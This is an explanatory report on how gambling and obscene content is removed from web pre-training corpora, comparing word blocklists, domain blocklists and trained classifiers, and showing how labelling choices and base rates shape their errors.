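# Removing gambling and obscene content from web pre-training corpora: how trained content classifiers are built and where they fail

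## What do gambling and obscenity filters remove from web text, and why?

Gambling and obscenity filters are programs that remove web pages promoting betting or containing sexually explicit text from a language model's pre-training corpus. This corpus is the very large body of text from which the model learns to predict each next token, or word fragment. Later tuning, called post-training, teaches the model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, but the model gets most of its vocabulary, facts and writing styles from the corpus. It also learns from any casino advertising and pornography the corpus contains.

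Modern pre-training corpora are too large for anyone to read in full. Reflection AI trained its open-weight model Beam on 23.8 trillion tokens, 40% of them general web text in English and other languages, according to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026). Much of the web text in such corpora comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that crawls public web pages and releases a new snapshot about once a month. The October 2026 snapshot holds 2.16 billion pages, by Common Crawl's own count. Both academics and commercial developers use Common Crawl. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), for example, lists Common Crawl text among that model's training data.

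### From raw pages to a corpus

A crawled page arrives as HTML, and most of it is menus, scripts and layout code rather than prose. The first step is therefore text extraction, which keeps the words and drops the rest. Common Crawl's *May 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) lists compressed sizes of 86.48 tebibytes for the raw page files and 5.85 tebibytes for the extracted text, about a fifteenth as much.

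Language identification comes next, so that a developer building a Thai corpus, for example, can set aside pages in other languages. Quality rules, which are crude tests of form, then remove pages that contain the placeholder text "lorem ipsum", curly braces (a sign of computer code), or too few words. Deduplication deletes copies by comparing either web addresses or the text itself. Content filters come last. Phatthiyaphaibun, Udomcharoenchaikit and colleagues (2025) followed this order for a Thai corpus in *Mangosteen*, adapting an earlier English pipeline called Dolma.

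A content filter removes a page because of what it is about or promotes, no matter how well it is written. A polished erotic story should pass a quality filter but fail a content filter, and a garbled recipe should do the reverse. In practice, the two filters remove many of the same pages because much pornography and casino promotion is badly written.

Not everyone keeps to this order. Reflection AI started with 245 billion raw HTML pages, parsed them and deleted exact duplicates, which left 97 billion documents. It then sorted the documents by subject and language and cleaned each group separately. The general English group began at 100.8 trillion tokens. Removing near-duplicates cut it to 47.0 trillion, hand-built rules to 14.9 trillion, and a trained quality classifier to 6.7 trillion, a total reduction of about 93%. Reflection AI presents these steps as tests of duplication and quality,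 but they must also have removed some pornography and betting spam, which makes it hard to tell how much a separate content filter contributed.

### Where the two categories begin and end

Datasets and courts use the word "obscene" differently. Most people who filter web text use it to mean pornography. But in the comment data that Google's Jigsaw unit released in 2018 for training toxicity detectors, the "obscene" label mostly marks swearing. A classifier trained on that label will flag a page of non-sexual swearing and may well miss a sex scene written in polite words. American courts, following a 1973 Supreme Court test, treat sexual material as obscene only if (among other conditions) it lacks serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value, which leaves a great deal of pornography lawful. In this report, obscene content means sexually explicit text, lawful or not, with or without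 swear words.

Erotic fiction counts as obscene. Contraception advice, a court judgment in a rape case and a museum's notes on a nude do not, though a careless filter may remove all three. Escort listings and gossip sites that rely on suggestive captions are harder to classify, and developers could reasonably disagree about them.

Gambling content is text that promotes or is used to operate betting, casinos or lotteries, such as a page of sign-up bonuses or a "review" that earns its author a commission for each new player. Much other text uses the same vocabulary to discuss gambling without selling it. Examples include a newspaper report on a match-fixing trial, a statute that sets out licensing conditions, a helpline's advice for people who cannot stop betting, and a textbook that explains probability with dice and a roulette wheel.

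Gambling is in one respect harder to filter than obscenity, because the filter has to distinguish pages by their purpose. Explicit text is explicit whoever publishes it, but a table of football odds may be an advertisement on a bookmaker's site and plain information in a newspaper. Legality is not a consistent test either, because it varies by country. Licensed firms advertise betting openly in Britain, while gambling websites are illegal in Thailand. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues nevertheless found text from such sites in FineWeb2, a multilingual corpus that its makers had already cleaned.

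### Two ways to be wrong

Any filter removes some harmless pages (false positives) and keeps some gambling or obscene pages (false negatives). As an invented example, suppose a filter for sexual text runs over 100,000 pages, of which 2,000 are sexually explicit.

| | Filter removes | Filter keeps | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit pages | 1,800 | 200 (false negatives) | 2,000 |
| Harmless pages | 600 (false positives) | 97,400 | 98,000 |
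| All pages | 2,400 | 97,600 | 100,000 |

Precision is the share of removed pages that belonged to the target category, here 1,800 out of 2,400, or 75%. Recall is the share of target pages that the filter removed, here 1,800 out of 2,000, or 90%. The filter's decisions are correct for 99.2% of all pages, but this is a poor measure of its performance because a filter that removed nothing would be correct for 98%.

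At the same error rates, this filter would throw away about 13 million harmless pages from the October 2026 crawl of 2.16 billion pages and leave about 4.3 million explicit ones in place.

Most trained filters are classifiers that learn from labelled examples to give each page a score. The filter removes pages that score above a threshold the developer chooses. Raising the threshold keeps more harmless pages but also more explicit ones. No classifier separates the two groups perfectly on web text, so any threshold will remove some harmless pages, keep some explicit ones, or both.

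Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all pages that belong to the category, which is 2% in the table. If explicit pages were ten times rarer and the filter had the same error rates, it would catch 180 of 200 explicit pages and still remove about 611 harmless ones, and precision would drop from 75% to about 23%. Precision measured on a test set that is half pornography is therefore a poor guide to precision on a crawl.

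### How much of it there is

*What's in the Box?* (Luccioni and Viviano, 2021) gives an early estimate of how common sexual text is in web crawls. Luccioni and Viviano took a random 1% of the files in the November/December 2020 crawl, filtered the pages by language, and searched the remaining 5,835,339 for words and phrases taken from adult websites. They found at least one listed term on 2.36% of pages, three or more on 1.36%, and ten or more on 0.73%.

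The answer therefore varies threefold with the threshold, and it is not obvious which figure to prefer. A page with one listed word might be a health leaflet, while a page with ten is much more likely to be pornography. Erotic writing that avoids the listed words would be missed at all three thresholds. Luccioni and Viviano compared three detectors for hate speech, but they found no trained classifier for sexual text to compare with their word list, so the audit can't be used to tell how many of the flagged pages were really explicit.

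Luccioni and Viviano also scored the same pages by perplexity, a common quality test that measures how badly a language model trained on clean text, such as Wikipedia, predicts each page. They split their sample into equal thirds by this score. Pages with ten or more sexual terms made up 0.08% of the best third and 1.98% of the worst, so roughly nine in ten of all such pages were in the worst third. Cutting that third would have removed most of the plainly pornographic pages without a content filter. Pages with at least one sexual term were spread more evenly, at 1.81% of the best third and 3.97% of the worst. Presumably some of these are harmless, and others are better-written sexual text that only a content filter would find.

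A later study, *Towards Safer Pretraining* (Mendu, Yenala and colleagues, 2025), used a large language model to assess 3 million whole pages and classed between 2.1% and 4.1% of them as toxic, depending on the corpus. Its five categories of harm were hate and violence, ideological harm, sexual content, illegal activities and self-inflicted harm. Sexual content made up 2.2% of pages from Common Crawl, compared with 0.5% in C4 and 0.9% in FineWeb, two corpora that had already been cleaned. If the 2.2% share still held in October 2026, that month's crawl would contain about 48 million such pages. The 2.2% figure is close to Luccioni and Viviano's 2.36%, but the two are not directly comparable, because theirs counts pages containing a listed word and the later figure counts pages that a model judged harmful.

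Gambling is not one of the five categories, and Luccioni and Viviano did not count it either, so the range of 2.1% to 4.1% does not measure how much betting promotion a crawl contains. Much less research has been published on gambling text than on sexual text, including on how common it is.

### What developers have said they remove

A few developers have documented that they filter sexual text. According to OpenAI's 2023 *GPT-4 System Card*, the company combined its own trained classifiers with a word list to find documents likely to contain "inappropriate erotic content", and removed those documents before pre-training. OpenAI described its aim as reducing the quantity of such text, which is a more modest goal than eliminating it. The word "inappropriate" also implies that some erotic text was acceptable, but OpenAI did not explain where it drew the line.

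Reflection AI made a similar statement in November 2026, saying that it had filtered "not safe for work" content and removed sensitive personal data from Beam's corpus, and that it plans more tailored detection of individual harms. Neither company's statement mentions gambling or includes a count of removed pages or an error rate. The statements show that filtering sexual text is an accepted part of building a model, but they provide little evidence of how well it works.

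### Why take it out

There are three reasons to filter out gambling and obscene content, and they call for different filters. They are easy to confuse because all three may apply to a single page of casino spam.

One reason for filtering is that some text is illegal, or unwelcome to the authorities, where a developer does business. Sexual material involving children is the clearest case, and OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6 lists it among the content that the company's safety classifiers help keep out of training. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, providers of general-purpose models in the European Union publish a summary of their training data that includes details about the removal of illegal content. OpenAI's summary for GPT-6 Astra lists keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching (comparing a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files) as measures the company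 may use to remove such content.

Chinese regulators have sought to exclude more than illegal content. The State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025) took effect on 1 November 2025. Under an earlier draft, developers were not to collect data from any source in which more than 5% of the information was "illegal and unhealthy". Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, introducing their English version of the *Draft for Feedback*, listed pornography first among examples of output the standard aims to prevent.

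The pages a filter must remove to comply with the law vary by country. OpenAI acknowledged in the GPT-4 system card that it had designed and tested its safety measures mostly in English and from a US-centric perspective. A filter built that way may miss a betting page that is legal in one country but illegal in another.

Gambling and obscene pages can also waste training compute, apart from any moral or legal concerns. Betting and pornography sites often produce pages from templates, repeating the same paragraphs with a different casino or performer's name. Because the training budget is fixed, each such page takes the place of better text. Developers who are short of fresh text can repeat good pages instead of including the spam. Reflection AI had 13.7 trillion unique tokens for a run of 23.8 trillion, and found that repeating the better English pages more often than the weaker ones gave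 roughly 10% more progress per unit of computing than sampling them evenly. Its test models also needed about a quarter less computing to reach the same performance on general web text when it chose pages with its own quality classifier instead of an older public one.

Those gains come from selecting for quality in general. Reflection AI did not measure how much removing gambling or sexual pages contributes on its own. If a developer only wants to avoid waste, a page's subject hardly matters. Deduplication and quality rules remove most of the wasteful text, and the developer has no reason to delete an original, well-edited erotic novel.

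The remaining reason is that such text may make a model behave badly, and this reason applies to the novel too. Luccioni and Viviano argued that adult websites contain a great deal of sexual violence against women, especially women of colour, and that a model trained on them may reproduce and amplify those biases. One of their hate-speech detectors flagged many adult pages because they described violence against particular ethnic groups, so hate speech and adult content partly overlap. They added that a model cannot judge whether its output is appropriate, so even a small proportion of this material creates a risk that certain prompts will elicit it, perhaps in a chatbot or a toy that a child is using.

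This argument is plausible, and Luccioni and Viviano claimed no more than that. They did not train any models with or without the pages they had found. A similar worry about gambling would be that a model might repeat casino advertisements or steer people towards betting sites. Neither they nor Mendu and colleagues examined this.

Whether a filter should remove an ordinary page depends on the developer's reason for filtering. For example, a corpus might contain a licensed British casino's advertisement, copied across a thousand sites, and a lawful erotic novel. A developer who only has to comply with British law can keep both. A developer who wants to save computing would remove the advertisement and keep the novel, and one who is building a talking toy would probably remove both.

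## Why are lists of banned words and websites not enough?

Blocklists are the simplest content filters. A word blocklist removes any page that contains a banned word, and a domain blocklist removes every page from a banned website. Developers still use both because they take little compute and need no training. But word lists remove a lot of harmless text, and domain lists miss much of the pornography on the web and probably most of the gambling.

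### One bad word is enough

The most closely studied word list began at Shutterstock, a stock-photo company that wanted to keep certain words out of its search suggestions. Shutterstock chose the words by asking "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" and admitted that the answers were subjective (*Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words*, 2012). That subjectivity hardly matters in a search box, where wrongly banning a word removes only one suggestion.

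Google researchers then applied the list to whole web pages. *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019) introduced C4, a corpus made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. They removed any page that contained a word on the list, regardless of the page's length or the sense of the word. "Sex" is on the list, so one mention of sex discrimination is enough to remove a long court judgment.

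*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 made with and without the banned-word list. The list cut the corpus from 395 million pages to 365 million and from 198 billion tokens to 156 billion, removing about 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged roughly 1,400 tokens, compared with about 430 for the pages that stayed.

Erotic stories may account for some of that difference, but the rule also removes long pages more often because they have more chances to contain a listed word. Suppose harmless prose contains a listed word once in every 10,000 words. A 400-word page then has about a 4% chance of removal, and a 5,000-word page about 39%.

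Dodge and colleagues took a random 100,000 of the pages the list had removed and used a program to sort them by vocabulary into 50 groups. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. The 31% only approximates the list's precision, because Dodge and colleagues judged groups rather than single pages and the list also contains slurs. Still, they concluded that many of the removed pages were neither sexual nor offensive.

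The mistakes affected some groups more than others. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English and 7.2% of the rest. Dodge and colleagues identified the dialects with a model trained on tweets, so the exact rates for web pages are uncertain, but the gap is very wide. The list was also especially likely to remove pages that mentioned a sexual orientation.

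The list also missed pages. Mendu and colleagues put sexual content at 0.5% of C4, which implies that about 1.8 million such pages got past the list and the other cleaning rules. Dodge and colleagues recommended against using word blocklists on web text at all.

Shutterstock's list catches little casino advertising, which can be written without offensive words. A gambling word list would probably remove even more acceptable pages than the obscenity list does, because pages that only discuss betting use the same words as gambling sites.

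### Banning whole websites

Several corpora rely on UT1, a domain blocklist from Université Toulouse Capitole in France that schools commonly use to control internet access. People and crawling programs add entries, and the maintainer, Fabrice Prigent, updates the list two or three times a week. UT1 has separate sections for adult and gambling sites, but also for newspapers, cooking and websites suitable for young children, so a developer has to choose which sections to apply.

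The adult section is by far the largest. Université Toulouse Capitole's *UT1 Blacklists* (2017), a public mirror of the list, had 4,642,992 adult entries and 5,661 gambling entries in October 2024, or about 820 to one. Another section contained 69 gambling sites licensed in France. A ratio that extreme more likely reflects what the list's contributors looked for than what is on the web, although the web may well have more pornography sites than casinos.

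*Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (Abadji, Ortiz Suarez and colleagues, 2022) used the UT1 list to mark adult pages in OSCAR 22.01, a multilingual corpus. The list's adult section had roughly 3.7 million records at the time, but it matched only 32,870 of about 52 million French documents, or 0.06%. That is less than a tenth of the share of pages on which Luccioni and Viviano had found ten or more sexual terms. Differences in language and cleaning between the two samples can't easily explain so large a gap. Abadji and colleagues suspected that the list was missing a lot, because an earlier audit of OSCAR had found more adult content, and they suggested trying trained models next.

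Abadji and colleagues also read the first 100 French documents that the list had marked. They judged 77 to be sexually explicit, including some educational pages. Most of the other 23 came from websites that did not belong on the list, and they guessed that the addresses had once belonged to adult sites. Another 1,063 marked documents, about 3% of the total, came from tetu.com, the website of a French gay magazine. The first 100 documents are not a random sample, so 77% is only a rough estimate of the list's precision.

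Kargaran, Yvon and Schütze (2024) checked *GlotCC*, a corpus covering more than 1,000 languages, against UT1, which by then listed 3.5 million adult domains. Mainly because of UT1's false positives, they marked the matching pages instead of deleting them, and left the decision to whoever uses the corpus. This caution makes particular sense for small languages. Of GlotCC's 1,275 language categories, 566 have fewer than ten documents each, so deleting one page by mistake could remove much of the corpus's text in that language.

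### Judging a page by its address

*The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* (Penedo, Malartic and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for filtering pages by web address alone. RefinedWeb is an English corpus of five trillion tokens, built to train the Falcon models. Its adult-content filter does not use a page's text.

The filter first checks each page's domain against a list of 4.6 million banned domains, which Penedo and colleagues took from ten sections of UT1. About 99% of these are adult sites, and only 1,365 are in the gambling section. Before using the list, they tested it on 832 million pages, of which 6.04 million (0.73%) matched. They then inspected by hand every entry that matched more than 4,000 pages, and found blogging platforms and pop-culture news sites among them. They removed the domains listed by mistake, which numbered fewer than 100 but accounted for a significant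 portion of the matching pages.

The filter then looks for suspicious words in the addresses of the remaining pages, using three lists:

| Word list | What counts as a match | Matches needed to remove a page | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | The letters anywhere in the address, even split by dots or hyphens | 1 | "xvideos", "groupsex" |
| Hard | The whole word | 1 | "porn", "xxx", "orgy" |
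| Soft | A word that is suspicious only in company | 2 | "sex", "webcam", "escort" |

The filter would therefore keep an address containing "sex-education" but remove one containing "sex-webcam". Penedo and colleagues kept "ass" off the strict list because it would have matched "Massachusetts". All the example words they published are sexual, so the filter may depend almost entirely on UT1's short gambling section to find casino sites.

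They ignored the text for two reasons. Earlier research had found that trained content classifiers remove too much writing by minorities, and the C4 audit had shown that word lists remove legal and medical pages. An address filter also takes little compute, because it runs before the compute-intensive step of extracting text from each page.

The argument about word lists is sound, but the one about classifiers is weaker. Classifiers do make such mistakes, but *What Are They Filtering Out?* (Stranisci and Hardmeier, 2025) found that three toxicity classifiers each removed fewer sentences about people than Shutterstock's word list did. Address filters also reflect the judgments of the people who compile them. Somebody put Têtu's website on the adult list, and any corpus builder who applies the list unchecked repeats that decision. A wrong entry removes every page on the site, and one entry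 in Penedo and colleagues' trial matched 79,000 pages.

However, mistakes of this kind are easy to find and fix, because people can check a few hundred or thousand large websites but not millions of separate classifier decisions. Errors on smaller sites, which matched fewer than 4,000 pages each, presumably stayed in the list.

The pipeline in *FLUX* (2026) still filters pages by address, first with UT1 and then with three lists of bad words. On 10,000 files from a 2025 crawl, UT1 removed 12,057 documents and the word lists removed another 3,284. Together they held about 0.3% of the tokens. That is far below Mendu and colleagues' figure of 2.2% of pages for sexual content, so unless such pages are much shorter than average, most of them probably get through an address filter.

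### Bad pages on good sites

A domain list works best when everything on a website is of one kind. If a newspaper publishes a bookmaker's sponsored articles, or a fiction forum has an erotic section, the developer must either remove the whole site or keep all of it. The UT1 blocklist can also list individual pages, but somebody has to find each one, and its section for partly adult sites had only 157 entries in October 2024.

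Security blocklists have a similar problem. *Uncovering the Role of Support Infrastructure in Clickbait PDF Campaigns* (2024) tracked PDF files that criminals upload to other people's websites to lure visitors into scams. Over 17 months of daily checks, Google's Safe Browsing blocklist appeared to take no action against files on well-known, reputable domains. Google may have good reasons not to block a trusted site over one bad file. The study did not cover gambling or pornography, but a corpus builder with a domain list also has to choose between blocking a whole site and letting its bad pages through.

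### New sites

New websites are a bigger problem, because a domain list can only contain sites that somebody has already found. In *Real-PGDN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how many new domains carry pornography or gambling, and to detect them early. They collected 1,522,363 domain names registered between 10 and 16 August 2024 and checked each daily for at least two weeks.

Researchers labelled 2,000 domains by hand as pornography, gambling or other, and made altered copies of some to bring the set to 4,000. In some copies they deleted the page's title or part of the technical data, because real records often have gaps. In others they altered letters, turning "Porn" into "P0*n", because real sites disguise their titles this way.

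One classifier works in two steps. First, a language model converts the page's title into 384 numbers, which a small neural network uses to classify whether the site looks like pornography or gambling. Then a random forest, which combines many decision trees, classifies the site using that result and 19 technical measurements, such as how often the domain switches between servers, who issued its security certificate and how many digits are in its name. If a page has no title, the first step defaults to "no" and the classification depends on the technical measurements.

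The classifier reached 97.88% precision and 94.74% recall, averaged over five tests. Without the titles, a random forest still reached 96.06% precision and 92.41% recall, so most of the useful information was in the technical records. Wang and colleagues found that using the full text of each page barely helped and sometimes made the results worse, perhaps because much of the text was generic.

This is a good result for a security team, but it doesn't carry over directly to a pre-training corpus, because someone filtering an archived crawl has the page and its address, not two weeks of server records. The base rate is also different. The reported scores imply that about 35% of the test domains were pornography or gambling. If only 2% of sites were, precision would drop to about 64% at the same error rates. The scores may also be inflated. If Wang and colleagues made the altered copies before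 separating training from test data, versions of the same domain could have ended up in both.

They then ran the classifier on a tenth of the week's domains, and it labelled 29,381 of them, or 19.3%, as pornography or gambling. For the whole week that would be about 294,000. Between the version that Penedo and colleagues described in 2023 and the October 2024 mirror, UT1's adult section grew by about 127,000 entries and its gambling section grew from 1,365 to 5,661. The list can't be keeping up with new sites, although it misses fewer than 294,000 relevant ones a week, because Common Crawl will never visit many of these domains and some will disappear within weeks.

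A domain can also change after someone checks it. Wang and colleagues followed 100 domains that began as parked, unfinished or apparently normal pages and later became pornography or gambling sites. Their classifier flagged 71 before the change and another 13 on the day it happened. Because all 100 domains changed, the test could not measure false alarms. The study shows that a harmless site can become an online casino within three weeks of registration, and OSCAR's false positives suggest that the reverse also happens. A list is therefore most reliable for a crawl made at about the same time as the list.

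### What lists are still good for

Domain lists work well for large, established pornography sites, where one correct entry removes thousands of pages before the developer has to extract their text. They also work in any language. This is useful for a corpus like GlotCC, since few of its languages are likely to have labelled examples of obscene text to train a classifier on.

A classifier that reads the page can catch much of what a list misses, such as a casino site registered last week or an erotic story on a general forum, so some developers use both. OpenAI did this for GPT-4, and Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey of 55 technical reports recorded both rules and a classifier for Google's Gemma. Other developers have documented only one of the two methods for harmful content. According to *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), the FineWeb corpus and Meta's Llama 3 used address blocklists, while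 Dolma used fastText classifiers, which are fast enough for very large corpora. It is hard to say how common the combination is because, as Stranisci and Hardmeier found, developers now tend not to publish their filtering code or results.

Developers usually combine lists with a classifier to save compute, because the classifier doesn't have to score pages that a list has already removed. But a developer can also have the classifier check pages from listed domains instead of deleting them automatically. The classifier could then keep articles from the gay magazine Têtu and still remove pornography, unless it had learned to treat writing about gay people as obscene.

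## How are pages labelled to train a classifier?

A classifier learns to reproduce the labels on its training pages, including the wrong ones. Random mistakes do limited damage because they mostly cancel out over many examples, but a classifier learns consistent mistakes as readily as correct labels. If every training page about breast cancer is labelled "obscene", the classifier learns to label such pages obscene, and a test set with the same mistake won't reveal the error.

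Labels can come from word lists, domain lists, datasets made for another purpose, a large language model, or people who read the pages. Each source produces its own consistent errors. Human labelling is the slowest and most expensive, so developers often train on cheaper labels and keep human labels for testing.

### Words and domains

The easiest method is to count listed words. Phatthiyaphaibun and colleagues, for instance, labelled a Thai page as adult or gambling content if it contained at least three different words from that category's list. A single mention of sex is therefore not enough to label a page as adult content, but a helpline's advice to problem gamblers could easily contain "casino", "bet" and "jackpot", and the classifier would learn to treat such advice as gambling. The method may also label an erotic story as harmless if the story avoids the listed words.

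Labelling pages by domain doesn't depend on particular words. Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2024) did this with a public list of 228,254 pornographic domains for *WanJuan-CC*, an English corpus built from about 68 billion Common Crawl documents. They took 100,000 pages from the listed domains and another 100,000 from other websites.

Labelling pages by whether their site is on a list of pornography sites causes errors in both directions. A pornography site's privacy policy and contact page would be labelled as pornography. Some pages from unlisted sites would be pornography but labelled as not, perhaps 2,200 of them if the 2.2% rate that Mendu and colleagues found in Common Crawl applies.

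Jin and colleagues therefore checked the labels with Perspective API, an online service from Google's Jigsaw unit that scores text for toxicity and sexual content. They counted a page as pornographic if it scored above 0.1 and as harmless if it scored below. This left 60,000 pages, half pornographic and half harmless. People labelled a few thousand of these by hand as a test set, and the rest went into training.

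A threshold of 0.1 is low, so pages that the service rated only faintly sexual were labelled as pornography. The finished classifier also flagged too many pages. At a threshold of 0.3, it caught 99% of the pornographic test pages, but 21% of the pages it flagged were harmless.

The published scores imply that about half of the test pages were pornographic, and that the classifier flagged roughly a quarter of the harmless ones. On the whole corpus, it flagged only 7.3% of all pages, even at a lower threshold of 0.2, so it can't have flagged a quarter of the harmless pages there. The harmless pages in the test must have been unusually hard to classify, perhaps because many came from adult websites.

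The 7.3% figure is a better clue to how the classifier performed on the corpus. If 2.2% of the pages in the corpus were sexually explicit, then about 70% of the pages the classifier marked were harmless, even if it caught every explicit page. The true share in WanJuan-CC may be different, and Jin and colleagues may have counted milder material as pornography. But they had already removed duplicates and badly formatted text, which should have made pornography rarer.

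### Comments from Wikipedia

For toxicity, Jin and colleagues took their labels from about 230,000 comments that Jigsaw released in 2018. The comments come from the pages where Wikipedia editors discuss articles, and they have six possible labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate (hatred towards a group). According to *Towards Building a Robust Toxicity Predictor* (2024), the last four are subtypes, so a comment with any of them also counts as toxic or severe toxic. Jin and colleagues merged all six into a single label, so a comment with any of the six became a positive example.

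Merging the labels gives the classifier more positive examples but removes the distinction that an obscenity filter needs. An insult to another editor's intelligence now has the same label as a sexual obscenity. The data contains no pornography sites or casino pages, so a classifier trained on it learns to recognize angry comments by Wikipedia editors. That is presumably why Jin and colleagues trained a separate classifier for pornography.

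They ran both classifiers alongside a blocklist of about 13 million domains and another of 36,289 words, which they kept conservative to avoid deleting too much.

| Filter in WanJuan-CC | Test precision | Test recall | Share of pages marked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pornography classifier | 79% | 99% | 7.3% |
| Toxicity classifier | 82% | 88% | 3.9% |
| Domain and word lists | – | – | 7.4% |
| All filters together | – | – | 14.3% |

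The shares add up to more than 14.3% because some pages triggered several filters. The toxicity scores come from Jigsaw's own test comments, so the classifier's accuracy on web pages could be quite different. The scores are also for a threshold of 0.5, whereas Jin and colleagues filtered the corpus at 0.2.

Jigsaw later released a larger set of about 2 million comments, in which "sexually explicit" is a separate attribute from "obscene", so a developer can look for sexual text without also collecting comments that only contain swearing. *Which one is more toxic?* (2022) describes the labels as fractions, where a score of 0.5 means that half the raters thought the attribute applied. These fractions are less reliable when few people rated the comment. With three annotators, one person's opinion moves the score by a third. *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?* (2021) found that some comments in the Jigsaw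 data had 3 annotators and one had 4,936.

Developers often borrow existing classifiers and datasets anyway. Stranisci and Hardmeier list Perspective API and fastText models trained on hate-speech data among the usual toxicity filters. Borrowing is especially tempting in languages with few labelled examples. *Apertus* (2025), the technical report on an open multilingual model, describes toxicity classifiers for nine languages. Positive examples were so scarce that the developers counted any text with a toxicity score above zero as harmful. For Chinese, they added comments from the Sina Weibo Sexism Review (SWSR) dataset, describing its labels as "sexuality-related toxicity". The labels mark sexism, however, and a comment can be sexist without being sexually explicit, or explicit without being sexist.

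In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) measured how much mismatches between label definitions matter. They built OpenAI's moderation classifier, which checks what people type into the company's models and what the models write back. Their metric was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision at every level of recall and is 1 for a perfect classifier. On sexual content labelled by OpenAI's definitions, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.97 and Perspective API scored 0.87. On Jigsaw's "obscene" comments, OpenAI's classifier scored 0.84 and Perspective scored 0.95. The definitions only roughly match, so neither comparison is quite fair, but each classifier did better on the labels closer to those it had learned from.

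The source of the text matters as well as the definition. A version of Markov and colleagues' classifier trained on about 90,000 public examples scored 0.70 for sexual content on real samples from OpenAI's service. It scored 0.73 after they added 69,000 synthetic examples, and 0.94 after they added 60,000 labelled samples from the service. They concluded that public datasets are useful for a first version but can make a later one worse. For someone filtering a crawl, the equivalent of those 60,000 samples is labelled pages from the crawl.

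### Asking a language model

A large language model can label crawled pages directly, following written instructions, at a fraction of the cost of human readers. Mendu and colleagues used this method to separate pages that promote a harm from pages that discuss it. They sort pages into three classes:

- **Safe** pages have nothing to do with the harm.
- **Topical** pages discuss it, as a university's article on how pornography affects relationships does.
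- **Toxic** pages promote it or are harmful in themselves, as a pornography site is.

A filter built on these classes would remove only the toxic pages. In a two-class dataset, the university's article doesn't clearly fit either class, so annotators may put it in either one. However, the written definition of toxic sexual content doesn't match its example. The definition mentions exploitation, non-consensual acts and underage material, which is much narrower than pornography, but the example page is an ordinary pornography site. When a model labels pages from a prompt, the labels depend on whether it follows the definition or the example.

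Mendu and colleagues needed pages with trustworthy labels to test their prompt. They took a million random Common Crawl pages and had OpenAI's GPT-4o pick out any that were even remotely connected with one of their five harms, which left about 50,000. From these they chose a varied sample, added some unrelated pages, and had two experts independently label the resulting 491 pages. The experts' agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.77, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then discussed the pages they had disagreed on and refined the guidelines.

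The final prompt had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.87 on toxic sexual content when measured against the experts. These scores are good, but they rest on at most 41 toxic sexual pages. If the prompt found 36 of the 41, its true recall could plausibly be anywhere from about 74% to 95%. The test also provides little evidence about pornography that the first GPT-4o search overlooked, since few such pages could enter the sample.

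GPT-4o is too expensive to run on billions of pages, so Mendu and colleagues had it label only 3 million, a million each from Common Crawl, C4 and FineWeb. They trained and tested a much smaller model, HarmFormer, on about 250,000 of these pages. They left out most of the safe pages so that the harmful classes would not be too rare.

| System | Who labelled the test pages | Precision, sexual | Recall, sexual |
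|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o prompt | Two human experts | 0.89 | 0.87 |
| HarmFormer | The GPT-4o prompt | 0.92 | 0.88 |

HarmFormer's scores measure how well it imitates the prompt, so they don't show that the small model is slightly better than the large one. If the prompt wrongly labels a page of sex education as toxic, the test counts HarmFormer as correct when it repeats the mistake and as wrong when it labels the page correctly.

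Suppose a crawl contains 100 explicit pages and the prompt finds 87 of them. If HarmFormer finds 88% of those 87, it catches about 77. It may also find some of the 13 that the prompt missed, but the test doesn't measure how many, so HarmFormer's true recall could be anywhere from about 77% to 90%.

Mendu and colleagues also tested the prompt and HarmFormer on 1,680 short, human-labelled samples that OpenAI had published with Markov and colleagues' paper. With all harms combined, the prompt had a precision of 0.72 and a recall of 0.91, and HarmFormer had 0.64 and 0.84. HarmFormer's precision for all harms had been 0.88 on the test labelled by the prompt. The drop shows how much a score can depend on who labelled the test, but some of it must come from OpenAI's different definitions and shorter texts, so it does not prove that HarmFormer is this imprecise on web pages.

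The labels also depend on the model that reads the prompt. Using the same prompt, Mendu and colleagues measured a recall across all harms of 0.79 for GPT-4o, 0.55 for Google's Gemini 2 Flash, and 0.23 for Gemma 2, a smaller Google model. They had tuned the wording on GPT-4o, so a developer who changes the model would need to tune and test the prompt again.

None of the work above covered gambling, but Wu, Guo and Mi (2026), in *Seeing the Unseen*, included it among 12 kinds of illicit promotion, along with pornography, drugs and counterfeit goods. Their texts were search-engine spam and Twitter posts, mostly in Chinese. They had a small open model, Mistral, classify each new text using labelled examples in the prompt. With 200 examples per prompt, it reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.94, compared with 0.95 for a version fine-tuned on 4,480 examples.

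Wu and colleagues describe this as needing 22 times fewer labels. That seems generous, because their method picks the examples most similar to each new text from a larger set that someone also has to label. Their findings about how the prompt can go wrong are more useful to a corpus builder. When they kept 32 examples but deleted the labels, the share of harmless texts that the model called illicit rose from 8% to 42%. The model was also more likely to call a text illicit when the examples placed nearest to it in the prompt were illicit. A developer who lists all the harmless examples first and the casino pages last will therefore get too many gambling labels, and these errors will be consistent enough for a classifier to learn.

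### Choosing the harmless examples

The harmless example pages should be chosen carefully, but developers tend to concentrate on finding pornography and casino pages and accept whatever harmless pages they get. A classifier learns whatever separates its two groups of examples. If the harmless group contains almost nothing about sex, the easiest difference to learn is whether a page is about sex.

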